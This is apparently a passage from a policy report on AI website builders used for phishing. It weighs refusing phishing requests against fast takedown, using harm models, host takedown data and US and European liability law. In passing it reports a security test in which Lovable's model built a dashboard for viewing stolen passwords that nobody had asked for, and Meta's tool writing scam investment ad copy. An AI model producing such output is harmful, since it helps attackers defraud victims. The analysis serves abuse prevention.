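| Share of harm that moves elsewhere (d) | Refusal helps only if takedown takes longer than |
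|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.4 hours |
| 0.25 | 3.6 hours |
| 0.50 | 7.1 hours |
| 0.75 | 12.9 hours |
| 0.90 | 17.8 hours |

### Takedown after nine hours and after one hour

With the example values, total harm is:

| Takedown time, from the first victim | Takedown alone | Refusal alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.565 |
| 1 hour | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.285 |

If takedown takes nine hours, using both takedown and refusal is best, although refusal removes only about a tenth of the harm that takedown leaves. If takedown takes one hour, adding refusal roughly quadruples total harm.

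Suppose that 100 attackers each run a campaign that would reach 1,000 victims. If the builder refuses nobody and removes every page after an hour, each campaign reaches 70 people, for a total of 7,000. If it also refuses half of the attackers, the 50 who get through reach 3,500 people. The 50 it refuses would have reached 50,000 people without takedown, and half of that harm still happens elsewhere, so they reach 25,000. The total is 28,500.

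The builder would see only the 3,500 victims on its own service, half as many as before. A company that judged its safeguards by its own abuse figures would conclude that refusal was working, even though the total number of victims had quadrupled.

### How refusal can send attackers to slower hosts

The result at one hour depends on other hosts being much slower than the builder. To measure how much hosts differ, Saha Roy and colleagues found 31,405 new phishing pages on 17 free website builders between November 2022 and May 2023, reported them to the companies and checked every ten minutes whether they were still up. They did the same for an equal number of self-hosted pages, which did not use a free builder.

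Combining their results with F(T) gives a rough estimate of the share of victims a campaign would reach on each host. For example, 000webhost removed 59% of the pages in a median of 45 minutes, by which time about 5% of the victims would have arrived. The other 41% of pages presumably reached all their victims, so the estimate is 0.59 × 0.05 + 0.41, or 44%.

| Host | Pages removed | Median removal time | Estimated share of victims reached |
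|---|---|---|---|
| 000webhost | 59% | 45 min | 44% |
| Wix | 65% | 2 h 16 min | 46% |
| Weebly | 59% | 1 h 39 min | 48% |
| Blogspot | 9% | 6 h 51 min | 96% |
| WordPress | 5% | 20 h 50 min | Nearly 100% |
| Self-hosted pages | 78% | 3 h 47 min | 43% |

These estimates assume that every removed page lasted for the median time and that its first victim came when the researchers found it. Neither assumption can explain such large differences between hosts. WordPress did not respond to any of the researchers' reports, while Weebly, Wix and 000webhost usually replied and then removed both the page and the account behind it. Saha Roy and colleagues warn that attackers may come to prefer builders that respond slowly.

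The value of d is roughly the share of refused attackers who carry on, multiplied by the share of their victims they can reach on the new host. Suppose a builder removes every page within an hour of the first victim, so that campaigns reach 7% of their victims. If the attackers it refuses move to self-hosted pages, refusal increases total harm once more than about 16% of them carry on. If they move to a host as slow to remove pages as WordPress was, the threshold is 7%.

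For a builder that performed like 000webhost, by contrast, refusal would slightly reduce total harm even if every refused attacker carried on with self-hosted pages. If they moved to a host like WordPress instead, refusal would do more harm than good only if at least 44% of them carried on.

A move away from free builders might therefore protect victims, contrary to the argument about slower hosts. Google's blocklist also covered 74% of the self-hosted pages, with a median delay of 51 minutes, and a much smaller share of the pages on builders. But the attacker might also switch to a phishing kit that catches more people than the AI-written page would have. In that case d could be greater than 1.

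### Finding the page in time

The builder can take down a phishing page within an hour of the first victim only if it finds the page within that hour. Daily scans, such as those Lovable told Proofpoint it had introduced, are much too slow.

Suppose a daily scan recognises every phishing page and the builder removes each one at once. Sites go live at random times and, for simplicity, catch their first victim immediately. The wait for the next scan is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 24 hours. For three-eighths of the sites, the scan comes within nine hours, when they have reached 31.5% of their victims on average. For half, it comes between hours 9 and 21, when the average is 81.5%. For the remaining eighth, it comes after hour 21, when every victim has visited. Across all sites, the average share of victims reached before removal is 0.375 × 0.315 + 0.5 × 0.815 + 0.125 × 1, or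 about 65%.

More frequent scans do far better:

| Perfect scan every | Victims reached with takedown alone | Total harm with refusal added (q = 0.5, d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 65% | 0.58 |
| 12 hours | 41% | 0.45 |
| 6 hours | 21% | 0.36 |
| 1 hour | 3.5% | 0.27 |

With a daily scan, refusal still lowers total harm in this example. With a scan every 12 hours or less, it raises it.

The builder has a short time to detect a real phishing site before its first victim arrives. In the timeline of Oest and colleagues, the first test visit came 58 minutes before the first victim. Allowing an hour for this reduces the daily scan's figure from 65% to 61%. But an attacker who works out when the scan runs can publish just after it and have almost a full day before the next one, which is long enough for an entire average campaign.

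A scan that finishes within those 58 minutes removes the page before anyone has typed in a password. Takedown then does the same job as a pre-publication check, although the page is briefly public. It also relies on much the same evidence, because there are no victims, unusual traffic or outside reports yet. A builder that wants T close to zero therefore has to judge pages from their code and their owner's account, with the same risk of stopping an honest user by mistake.

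### Pages the builder never finds

Even frequent scans miss some pages. Let u be the share of victims whose phishing page the builder never finds. If no replacement sites appear, harm with takedown alone becomes u + (1 − u)F(T), and refusal helps if d is below that figure.

In Saha Roy and colleagues' sample, about 14% of the malicious pages on free builders had no field for a password or other secret. Some forwarded visitors to a phishing page, some displayed one from another site inside a frame, and others offered malicious downloads. If a builder's scan checked only for forms and so missed pages that accounted for 14% of victims, attackers would reach 20% of victims instead of 7%, even with a one-hour takedown. With d at 0.5, refusal would still increase total harm. It would reduce harm only if the builder missed pages that accounted for more than about 46% of victims.

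A builder could detect most phishing sites and still have that value of u, because u is a share of victims rather than pages, and a few large campaigns catch most of the victims. By Oest and colleagues' figures, a builder that removed nine in ten phishing sites within an hour but missed the largest tenth would still let attackers reach about 90% of victims. If it missed the smallest tenth instead, the damage would be negligible. Large campaigns have stronger reasons to use cloaking, but they also attract more reports, so it is hard to predict whether a builder would miss the large campaigns or the small ones.

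The same problem affects q. Refusal most easily stops careless attackers, such as those who openly ask for a page that hides from scanners. Their pages are probably also the easiest for the builder to find later. If so, refusal mostly stops attacks that takedown would have dealt with quickly, so it does less good than a model with a single F(T) for all attackers would predict. But careless attackers may also be the most likely to give up when refused, which would make d lower for them.

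### Campaigns that are shorter or longer than average

At one hour, the result also depends heavily on the shape of F(T). According to Trusteer's 2010 figures, half of a campaign's victims arrive in the first hour. A takedown after one hour would then leave harm of 0.5, and adding refusal in the example would leave the same amount. If victims arrived any faster, refusal would reduce harm even if the builder took the site down after only an hour.

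Long campaigns favor takedown. If victims came at a steady rate over the 13.55 days that Oest and colleagues found for attacks grouped by domain, attackers would reach only 3% of them before a takedown at nine hours, and about 4% with a perfect daily scan. With d at 0.5, refusal would lower total harm only if takedown took longer than 6.8 days.

A builder that hosts both kinds of campaign needs the average of F(T) across them, weighted by the number of victims. Oest and colleagues' figures come from one company's customers, and Lee and colleagues doubt that these figures represent phishing in general. An AI site builder could calculate its own curve from when visitors submitted forms on the pages it has removed, at least for pages that sent the form data to its servers.

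### Replacement sites

Replacement sites strengthen the case for refusal, because each one reaches new victims before the builder removes it. If attackers put up an average of one replacement for each removed site (k = 1), a one-hour takedown leaves harm of 0.14 instead of 0.07. With d at 0.5, refusal then helps only if each removed site leads to seven or more replacements. With a four-hour takedown, one replacement is enough, because harm with takedown alone doubles from 0.28 to 0.56.

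If attackers also replace the replacements, k has to include those sites too. An attacker who puts up a new site after half of all takedowns creates 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 extra site per original.

With takedown at nine hours, one replacement brings the harm to 1.26, more than if the builder did nothing. This figure applies only if the replacement comes with new lures for new people, because an attacker who moves the same campaign to a new page has fewer victims left to reach.

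No source gives a value of k for AI site builders, but there are signs that it could be well above zero. *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports findings from the security company Akamai that attackers can put up replacements within hours by reusing phishing kits and hosting. One retail scam used more than 1,200 look-alike domains, so others could carry on when one went down. Some were existing spares, so the number does not show how many sites the attackers added after each takedown.

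Police operations show more clearly what happens after a takedown, though they remove whole services rather than single pages. In the second round of seizures that *Assessing the Aftermath* covers, all 11 sellers of denial-of-service attacks came back on new domains, after a median of 42 hours. The phishing service Tycoon 2FA recovered about as quickly. According to CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown*, an operation announced on 4 March 2026 seized 330 of its domains. The activity CrowdStrike observed fell to 25% of its earlier level for two days, then returned to normal. If it recovered fully on the third day, the seizure prevented the equivalent of a day and a half of attacks. Some of the domains in use afterwards dated from 2025, so the police had probably missed part of the network.

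### Attackers who leave after a takedown

The two methods are treated unequally in the formulas. An attacker whom the builder refuses is assumed to be able to cause harm elsewhere, but an attacker whose page the builder removes is assumed either to give up or to return to the same builder. This cannot be right when takedown is nearly instant, because an attacker whose page disappears before the first victim arrives is in much the same position as one whose page failed a pre-publication check. Yet the formulas give a harm of 0 after the takedown and d after the check.

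To correct this, suppose a fraction e of the harm that a takedown prevents happens on another host instead. With no replacements on the original builder, takedown alone leaves harm of F(T) + e(1 − F(T)), and refusal helps if d is below that amount. At one hour, with d at 0.5, refusal helps if e is more than about 0.46. If e equals d, refusal helps however fast the takedown is, although at one hour it only reduces total harm from 0.535 to about 0.52.

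The argument for dropping refusal therefore works only if takedown discourages attackers more than refusal does. That is plausible if the attacker has already sent thousands of emails whose links now lead to an error page. But most phishing emails send victims through a redirect, and an attacker who controls it can make the same links lead to a new page.

After the builder takes down a phishing page, a novice may also still have a working copy of the code, ready to upload to another host. Refusal would have left the novice without a page, so e could be higher than d for novices.

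No one has measured either value, but a builder could start to estimate both from its own records. It could check how often the destinations for stolen passwords in phishing projects on its platform later appear in phishing pages on other hosts, and compare the projects it blocked before publication with those it took down.

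## What United States law rewards

A builder choosing between refusal and takedown has to think about lawsuits as well as victims. A bank's customers might sue over stolen money, and the bank might sue over its copied logo. The two claims fall under different rules, which give the builder different incentives.

US copyright law has a safe harbour that depends on prompt removal. A company that doesn't meet its conditions loses the protection but isn't automatically liable, because the copyright holder still has to prove infringement. For most other claims, the main protection is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which doesn't require removal.

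A site builder may fight phishing even where the law gives it no reason to, because it needs browsers and security products to trust the domain its users' sites share.

### How Section 230 works

Section 230 grew out of a dispute about moderation. In 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a libellous message on one of its boards, because Prodigy had deleted other messages and so looked like a publisher. CompuServe had escaped liability in a similar case because it reviewed nothing in advance. The safest policy for an online service was therefore not to review messages. Congress passed Section 230 to change that, as the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, recounts in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008).

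A defendant must meet three requirements for immunity. It must provide or use an "interactive computer service", which covers almost any website or host. The claim must treat it as the publisher or speaker of the content, which includes a claim that it failed to remove a page. And the content must come from "another information content provider". The US Code (2017) defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because partial responsibility is enough, a company and its user can both be providers of the same page, in which case the company has no immunity for it.

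Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for rooms. It required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose what they would accept in a roommate. Fair housing groups sued. The court held that the site was not immune for the questions, which it had written, or for the profiles and search results it built from the required answers. But the site was immune for an open "Additional Comments" box, even though some subscribers used it to demand roommates of a particular race.

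The court's test is whether a website "contributes materially to the alleged illegality" of the content. An editor who corrects the spelling in a user's libel keeps the immunity, but loses it by deleting the word "not" from a statement that somebody "did not steal the artwork". A search engine that finds what a user types also keeps its immunity, because it is a neutral tool. The court added that judges should resolve close cases in favour of immunity. Three of the eleven judges thought the test was still too harsh on websites and would have protected the profiles and the search.

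A host's immunity does not depend on whether it takes down harmful content. The Ninth Circuit explained that a dating site was not liable for a fake profile of an actress because the site had only failed to detect and remove what a malicious user wrote. By the same reasoning, if an attacker uploaded a finished Northmere page to an ordinary host and the host ignored the bank's report for a month, the bank's customers would probably have no claim against the host.

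Section 230 also covers decisions to exclude users' material, so the owner of an honest shop that a host removes by mistake would also struggle to sue. The host therefore pays no damages for leaving phishing up or for taking honest sites down. If it cared only about legal costs, it would do whatever was cheapest to run, which might be very little. But it could also scan as much as it wanted without the risk that Prodigy faced.

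Under the US Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, the immunity does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

### When the builder's model wrote the page

Suppose a Northmere customer loses $2,000 and sues the AI site builder because nobody can find the attacker. The builder meets the first requirement, and the dispute is over who provided the page.

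The builder can argue that everything unlawful came from the attacker, who chose the bank, uploaded the screenshot, planned the theft and sent the phishing message. The builder offered an empty prompt box, much like the "Additional Comments" box, and its rules banned impersonation, as the dating site's rules banned fake profiles. A sign-in form is lawful, and the same code would have been harmless if requested by the bank's own contractor. If the question is close, the builder should win.

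The customer can reply that the comments box displayed what subscribers typed, while the builder displayed code that the attacker never wrote. The page was harmful because it looked like Northmere's, and the model made it look that way. The attacker pressed "publish", but that doesn't help the builder. Roommates.com made a similar argument about its subscribers, and the court answered that a projectionist who presses the last button is not the sole producer of the film.

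The customer seems to have the better argument for anything the model composed, but the answer should depend on how much the model added. A builder that only hosts a pasted phishing kit is in the same position as an ordinary host. If the attacker supplies all the text and images and the model only arranges them, the builder can compare itself to an editor who fixes spelling. The builder's position is weakest when the model adds something harmful that nobody requested, like the dashboard for viewing stolen passwords that Lovable produced in Guardio's test.

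### Court rulings on AI-written advertisements

The closest decisions concern scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a businessman sued Meta over ads in which scammers used his identity to promote fake cryptocurrency investments. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* describes his theory that Meta's tools combined the advertisers' images and text and used generative AI to optimise the result. The judge let the case continue because Meta's part in creating the ads was a disputed fact.

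*Bouck v. Meta* went further in March 2026. The plaintiffs, who had bought nearly worthless shares after clicking on ads for investment groups, alleged that the scammers had used a Meta tool that writes variations of an advertiser's text. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the order. Judge Richard Seeborg cited a Reuters journalist who had asked the tool for an ad about making 10% a week. The tool's new lines included a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg wrote that the scammers may have inspired such language, but that it "is still the creation of Meta".

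Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, call this conclusion unprecedented. They point out that the judge could have denied Meta immunity for materially contributing to the ads, without treating it as their creator.

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which involved the same kind of scam. The plaintiffs there complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, not that its AI had written them. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests that one can read the *Bouck* ruling as leaving newly generated material outside Section 230.

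Together, the two rulings imply that a victim suing the builder should base the claim on the writing of the page, not on its slow removal. Quick takedown would then leave fewer victims to sue but would be no defence against those who did, whereas refusing to write the page would prevent the claim from arising.

*Bouck* also concerns what a builder knows, because under California law someone who aids a fraud is liable only if they know about it. Meta argued that automated systems had reviewed the ads. Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use software and could not plead ignorance because of it, at least when the ads were so absurd that a glance would raise suspicion. He thought Meta might even have learned of the fraud when a scammer asked the tool for such an ad. Goldman objects that Seeborg gives only superficial treatment to the question of when a machine "knows" something.

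If other judges agree with Seeborg, a builder gains little by avoiding scans, because its model processes the request anyway. The easiest way for a builder to protect itself is to refuse openly criminal requests, like some of those sent to DeepSite. The worst course is to flag a page and then leave it up.

No court has made Meta pay on this theory. In June, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* because a federal statute bars certain state-law suits over false statements that lead people to buy securities. If Meta had helped write the ads, the false statements were its own and the statute barred the suit. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason.

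A fake bank page sells no shares, so a phishing victim wouldn't face that obstacle, but negligence law often bars claims for purely financial losses. Seeborg let the negligence claim in *Bouck* proceed anyway because the parties' contract did not cover the conduct. The Volokh Conspiracy doubts that ruling because California's highest court has applied the bar even to people who had no contract with each other.

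In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit took a broad view of what counts as a platform's own content. A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok showed her a video of a choking challenge. According to AI Standard of Care, a website on AI liability, the court considered algorithmic promotion a form of expression that could fall outside Section 230. If choosing a video for someone is the platform's own expression, writing a web page should be too. But *Suddeth* treats promotion as neutral, so courts are divided even on promotion, which is the easier question.

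Losing an early argument about immunity has also become more expensive. In August 2026 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection, so it may have to fight the whole case before a higher court considers the question. In 2008 the same court had written that Section 230 should spare websites "costly and protracted legal battles". Cope argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that services will remove more lawful speech to avoid this expense. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) is equally critical of the ruling. A small builder might now refuse every request that names a bank, even if it would probably win in the end.

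In January 2026, Swift wrote in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* that it was unsettled whether a generative model creates content or merely hosts it. As of early December 2026, no federal appeals court appears to have answered that question.

### Lawsuits about a product's design

Some plaintiffs avoid Section 230 by suing over how a company designed its product. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit against Snapchat after teenagers died in a car crash. Their parents blamed a filter that displayed the user's speed. The court held that the duty to design a safe product was separate from Snapchat's role as a publisher.

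AI companies can face similar claims. A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A court can decide both points without considering Section 230, but the immunity may come up later. Meta invoked it after losing a trial over social media addiction, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*).

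A phishing victim could claim that the builder should never have let an unverified account publish a copy of a bank's sign-in page. Such a claim looks hard to win, because product liability mainly covers injury and damaged property, and the victim was never the builder's customer. If such claims did succeed, the plaintiff's best evidence would be that the builder had skipped a cheap precaution. A builder worried about these claims would add simple checks before publication, such as one for misspelled brand names in addresses, and keep records to prove that it ran them.

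### Copyright and trademark claims by the bank

A fake Northmere page copies the bank's logo and perhaps its photographs and text. The bank can therefore bring copyright and trademark claims, which Section 230 does not block.

Congress added the copyright safe harbour, Section 512 of the copyright statute, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Mass Law Blog explains that a provider must have a policy on repeat infringers, respond quickly to takedown notices, and act on obvious infringement even without a notice, but does not have to search for infringement. The easiest way to qualify is to remove pages on notice, close repeat offenders' accounts and avoid looking for other infringement, because the company has to deal with whatever it finds. The rule for hosts covers material stored at a user's direction, and it is uncertain whether that includes a page the host's own model wrote.

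A copyright notice can be useful against phishing because the bank only has to identify the copied work, not prove fraud. But the bank can't send the notice until someone there has found the page.

The Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* weakened the threat of liability behind the safe harbour. Cox provides internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for music publishers and labels sent it 163,148 notices of illegal file sharing. Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, and a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

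The justices unanimously held that the provider was not liable for contributing to its subscribers' infringement, though two disagreed with the majority's reasons. Under the majority's rule, a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. The copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough.

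Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, wrote that the decision made the safe harbour obsolete. A provider could now sell a connection to a customer who said that another company cut them off for piracy. CircleID's *No Safe Harbor* similarly concludes that a provider can avoid liability by doing nothing, as long as it does not encourage infringement or build in features that help people infringe.

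An AI site builder still has good reason to answer notices after *Cox*. Cox supplied an internet connection and could not see what people did with it, but a builder's model writes the page and its servers store it. The bank could therefore accuse the builder of copying the material itself, and *Cox* limits liability only for copying by others. The Court also left in place a separate rule that holds companies liable when they can supervise the infringer and profit directly from the infringement.

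The Court takes a similarly narrow view of aiding and abetting. In her opinion, Sotomayor recounts *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack just by hosting the attackers' propaganda and recommending it as they did other content. Under a rule like that, a phishing victim would need evidence that the builder meant to help the phisher, and a fully automated service would rarely produce such evidence. California's rule is easier to satisfy because it requires knowledge and substantial assistance.

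Trademark law gives a builder more reason to act on individual reports. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the jeweller sued over counterfeits offered on eBay. eBay knew that sellers did this, and it removed the listings Tiffany reported. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that general knowledge did not make eBay liable. Tiffany had to show that eBay kept serving sellers after learning of particular infringing listings. The court also warned that a company could not deliberately avoid learning the facts once it had reason to suspect a listing.

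Under this rule, a builder would remove each page that a bank reports and not search for others. But a request that names Northmere and includes its logo might give the builder specific knowledge. eBay never faced this argument because it did not make the jewellery. *Cox* adds more doubt because it rejects copyright liability based on knowledge alone. Cotropia and Gibson (2026) warn in *Getting Online Copyright Right* that the decision's reasoning may unsettle other areas of intellectual property law.

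### Removal within 48 hours, or a ban on making the content

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule. A platform can comply by providing a request form and acting on valid requests in time, without looking for such images beforehand.

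The Act does not cover phishing. Oest and colleagues found that the average phishing campaign lasted about 21 hours, so a 48-hour deadline would come too late.

Minnesota regulates the making of such images instead. Its law took effect in August 2026 and allows fines of $500,000 per violation for companies whose tools create realistic nude images of identifiable people. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued on free speech grounds, but a federal judge refused in September to suspend the law while the case continues (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). Ticong's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (2026) reports that Grok had changed in the state before the ruling. The Minnesota Attorney General argues in the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that xAI's financial harm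 is minor because the company can adjust its tool.

A similar fine for phishing pages would make builders refuse far too many projects. Suppose a builder earns $25 from a typical project and expects a $500,000 fine for every phishing page it generates. It would expect to lose money on any project with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being phishing. Refusing those projects would turn away many honest users who need sign-in pages, whereas few honest users need a tool that undresses people in photographs.

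### Should immunity cover AI output?

Supporters of immunity can say that the user still decides what to make. A site builder turns a request into code much as older website tools turned clicks into pages, and nobody thinks those tools wrote their customers' fraudulent sites. Supporters can also point to the cost of lawsuits for small companies and to honest users, such as security trainers, whom a company afraid of being sued would turn away. Liability could also bring back the Prodigy problem, because some companies will want to flag fewer prompts if a flag becomes evidence of knowledge.

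The text of Section 230 is the main argument on the other side. Former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, has said that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates unlawful content, according to Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* predicts that AI companies will answer that their models only remix existing material, and argues that this defense should fail when the false information never existed before. A copied login page fits the remix argument better than an invented libel does, because the bank published the original. But rearranging other people's information may not be enough to qualify for immunity. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) includes a ruling that treated the data company LiveRamp as the provider of the dossiers in its marketplace.

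Opponents of immunity also argue on practical grounds that the builder sees the request, controls the code and can stop a page more cheaply than a bank or its customers can. With full immunity, it has no legal reason to spend anything on doing so. Denying immunity for what the model writes would still leave ordinary hosting protected, as *Suddeth* shows for the distribution of ads.

The opponents have the stronger case on the existing wording, but it is less clear that their reading would reduce phishing. It would punish a builder for writing a phishing page whether the builder removed the page before anyone visited or left it up for a week, although only the second page would have victims who could sue for their losses. The more people a judge or jury thought the builder could have protected by refusing, the stronger its incentive to refuse would be. Yet refusal can also send attackers to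 hosts that take pages down more slowly, and a court would never hear from the victims there.

In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed Section 230 immunity for claims based on generative AI. The bill contained no exception for a company that took its model's output down quickly, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

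## What European, British and other laws reward

An American host can ignore a phishing report and keep its immunity under Section 230, but a European host that does so can lose its protection from liability. British and Australian laws also require some companies to prevent fraud. Legislators wrote all these laws for hosts, marketplaces and social media, so it is often unclear whether the laws cover a company that both writes and hosts a page.

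| Law | Does it cover an AI site builder? | What it mainly rewards |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes as a host, but the exemption may not extend to pages its model wrote | Speed after notice |
| EU data protection law, after *Russmedia* | Rarely, for phishing | Checks before publication |
| EU Payment Services Regulation (not yet law) | Yes, as a host | Speed after notice |
| UK Online Safety Act | Probably for shared projects, uncertain for ordinary sites | Prevention, including refusal, and swift removal |
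| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Not in the first sectors the government has named | Prevention and proactive search |
| India's information technology rules | Yes, as a host | Speed after an official order |

### The hosting exemption in the Digital Services Act

Article 6 of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) exempts a host from liability for information that users provide, as long as the host doesn't know the information is illegal. Once it knows, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the information or block access to it. For damages claims, a host can also lose the exemption if it knows of facts that make the illegality apparent. The Act does not define "expeditiously" in hours.

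The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, list web hosting as an example of a hosting service (Council of the EU, 2022). They also explain that a host does not "know" of illegal content just because it is aware that some customers misuse its service. A report gives it knowledge only if the details would let a diligent company identify the content as illegal. An email complaining that a builder is full of phishing would not be enough, but the address of the fake Northmere page with a screenshot of the real one probably would be.

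A host that loses the exemption is liable only if the victim or the bank can identify a national law that the host broke. A court can still order an exempt host to take a page down.

Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires every host to offer an easy electronic way to report illegal content. A complete notice gives the content's exact address, the reasons it is illegal, the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. The host must then make a careful and timely decision. If it removes a site, Article 17 normally entitles the owner to an explanation. European hosts therefore have some legal reason to avoid mistaken takedowns, whereas Section 230 protects American hosts even when a takedown is mistaken.

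Under Article 22, online platforms must deal first with notices from trusted flaggers, which are expert organisations recognised by national regulators. An online platform is a host that also disseminates users' content to the public. According to the Council of the EU's text, a web-hosting service that acts as the infrastructure for somebody's website does not count as disseminating it. A builder's public gallery of projects might be a platform, while the fake Northmere page, at its own address, might be on ordinary hosting. A bank with trusted-flagger status could then have no right to priority for the page it most wants removed. Most small companies are also exempt from this duty.

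Under Article 7, a host does not lose the exemption merely because it searches for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and with care. This addresses the problem Prodigy faced in New York, where moderation itself created liability. Article 7 doesn't protect a host that finds a phishing page and leaves it up, because the host then knows about the page. Article 8 prohibits any general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for signs of illegal activity.

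The Act therefore permits proactive search but gives most hosts little legal reason to do it. A builder could comply by answering every good report within an hour and never scanning anything, even though most victims usually visit a phishing page before anyone detects it.

The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce the risks that their services create, including the spread of fraudulent content. PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026) reports that the European Commission has accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. An AI site builder would have these duties only if it counted as an online platform and was that large.

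### Who "provided" a page that the model wrote

The exemption covers only information provided by the user. An attacker who pastes in a phishing kit has clearly provided the page, but it is less clear who provides a page that the builder's model writes from a one-line prompt and a screenshot.

The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with similar disputes by asking whether a company's role was neutral or active, as *Platform responsibility in the European Union* explains. In *Google France* (2010), Louis Vuitton and other companies complained about advertisements that used their trademarks as search keywords. The Court held that Google could rely on the exemption if its role was technical, automatic and passive. It added that any part Google played in drafting the advertising text would be relevant.

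In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), a case about counterfeit and unauthorised cosmetics, the Court held that eBay would lose the exemption for listings it had promoted or whose presentation it had helped to optimise, because it would then have taken an active role. The Court also introduced the test of what a diligent company would have realised.

*YouTube and Cyando* (2021), about pirated music on YouTube and pirated medical textbooks on a file-hosting service, was more favourable to platforms. A company that plays an active role loses the exemption only if that role gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. Automatic indexing, a search function, recommendations and software that looks for pirated copies are not enough by themselves. But the Court also noted that YouTube played no part in creating the videos.

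A builder can argue that its role is neutral even when its model writes the whole page. The recitals protect a host that confines itself to "merely technical and automatic processing" of what the user provides, and a model turns the user's prompt into code automatically. The user asks for the page, decides whether it is good enough and publishes it. No employee of the builder sees it, so the builder knows no more about the page than YouTube knows about a new video.

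That argument works better for knowledge than for control. The model determines the wording, layout and code, and the builder decides how the model behaves. If improving the presentation of a seller's listing can count as an active role, writing the entire listing should too. The recitals also exclude from the exemption information that comes from the host itself. A court would therefore probably refuse the exemption for material the model produced, but as of early December 2026 the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on this.

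A court could treat the builder as two services, exempting it from liability for storing the page but not for writing it. The Act's recitals allow for companies that offer some services covered by the Act and others outside it. This split would resemble the distinction between the American rulings in *Suddeth* and *Bouck*, and removing the page quickly would again not fully protect the builder from liability.

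Liability would give builders a reason to refuse, but the strength of that reason depends on national law. Many national rules make a company pay only if it was careless, so a builder could defend itself by showing that it had sensible filters and removed the page quickly. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, are stricter because they do not require carelessness, but they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for stolen money.

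### Checks before publication after *Russmedia*

In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled against Russmedia, which ran a Romanian marketplace for classified advertisements, even though it had removed harmful content promptly. According to Mondaq's *Toward a two tier liability regime for online platforms*, an anonymous user posted an advertisement offering sexual services in a woman's name, with her photographs and contact details. Russmedia took it down soon after she complained, but other websites had already copied it.

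The Court based its decision on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. According to the CJEU's press release, *Data protection* (2025), a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before publication and check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. If neither is true, the marketplace must refuse to publish, as heise online notes in *Online marketplaces liable for third-party ads under GDPR*. The law firm Reed Smith thinks the judgment may move platforms from responding to notices towards preventive measures, because the hosting exemption does not override duties under the GDPR.

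The judgment requires checks before publication, but probably not for phishing. Sensitive data means information about matters such as health, religion, political opinions or sex life. When the Northmere page goes live, it contains a logo and an empty form, with no information about any particular person. Victims enter their passwords later, and a bank password is not sensitive data in this legal sense.

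Russmedia's terms let it reuse and distribute advertisements for its own commercial purposes, which helped make it responsible for the personal data in them. A builder that only stores a customer's site may have a more limited role. Woods (2025), a law professor at the University of Essex, notes that commentators disagree about how far the judgment applies to cases with different facts.

A builder would have more reason to worry about a fake escort profile or a page that published someone's medical records. It would need to scan projects before publication to find such pages, and it could check for phishing in the same scan with little extra effort.

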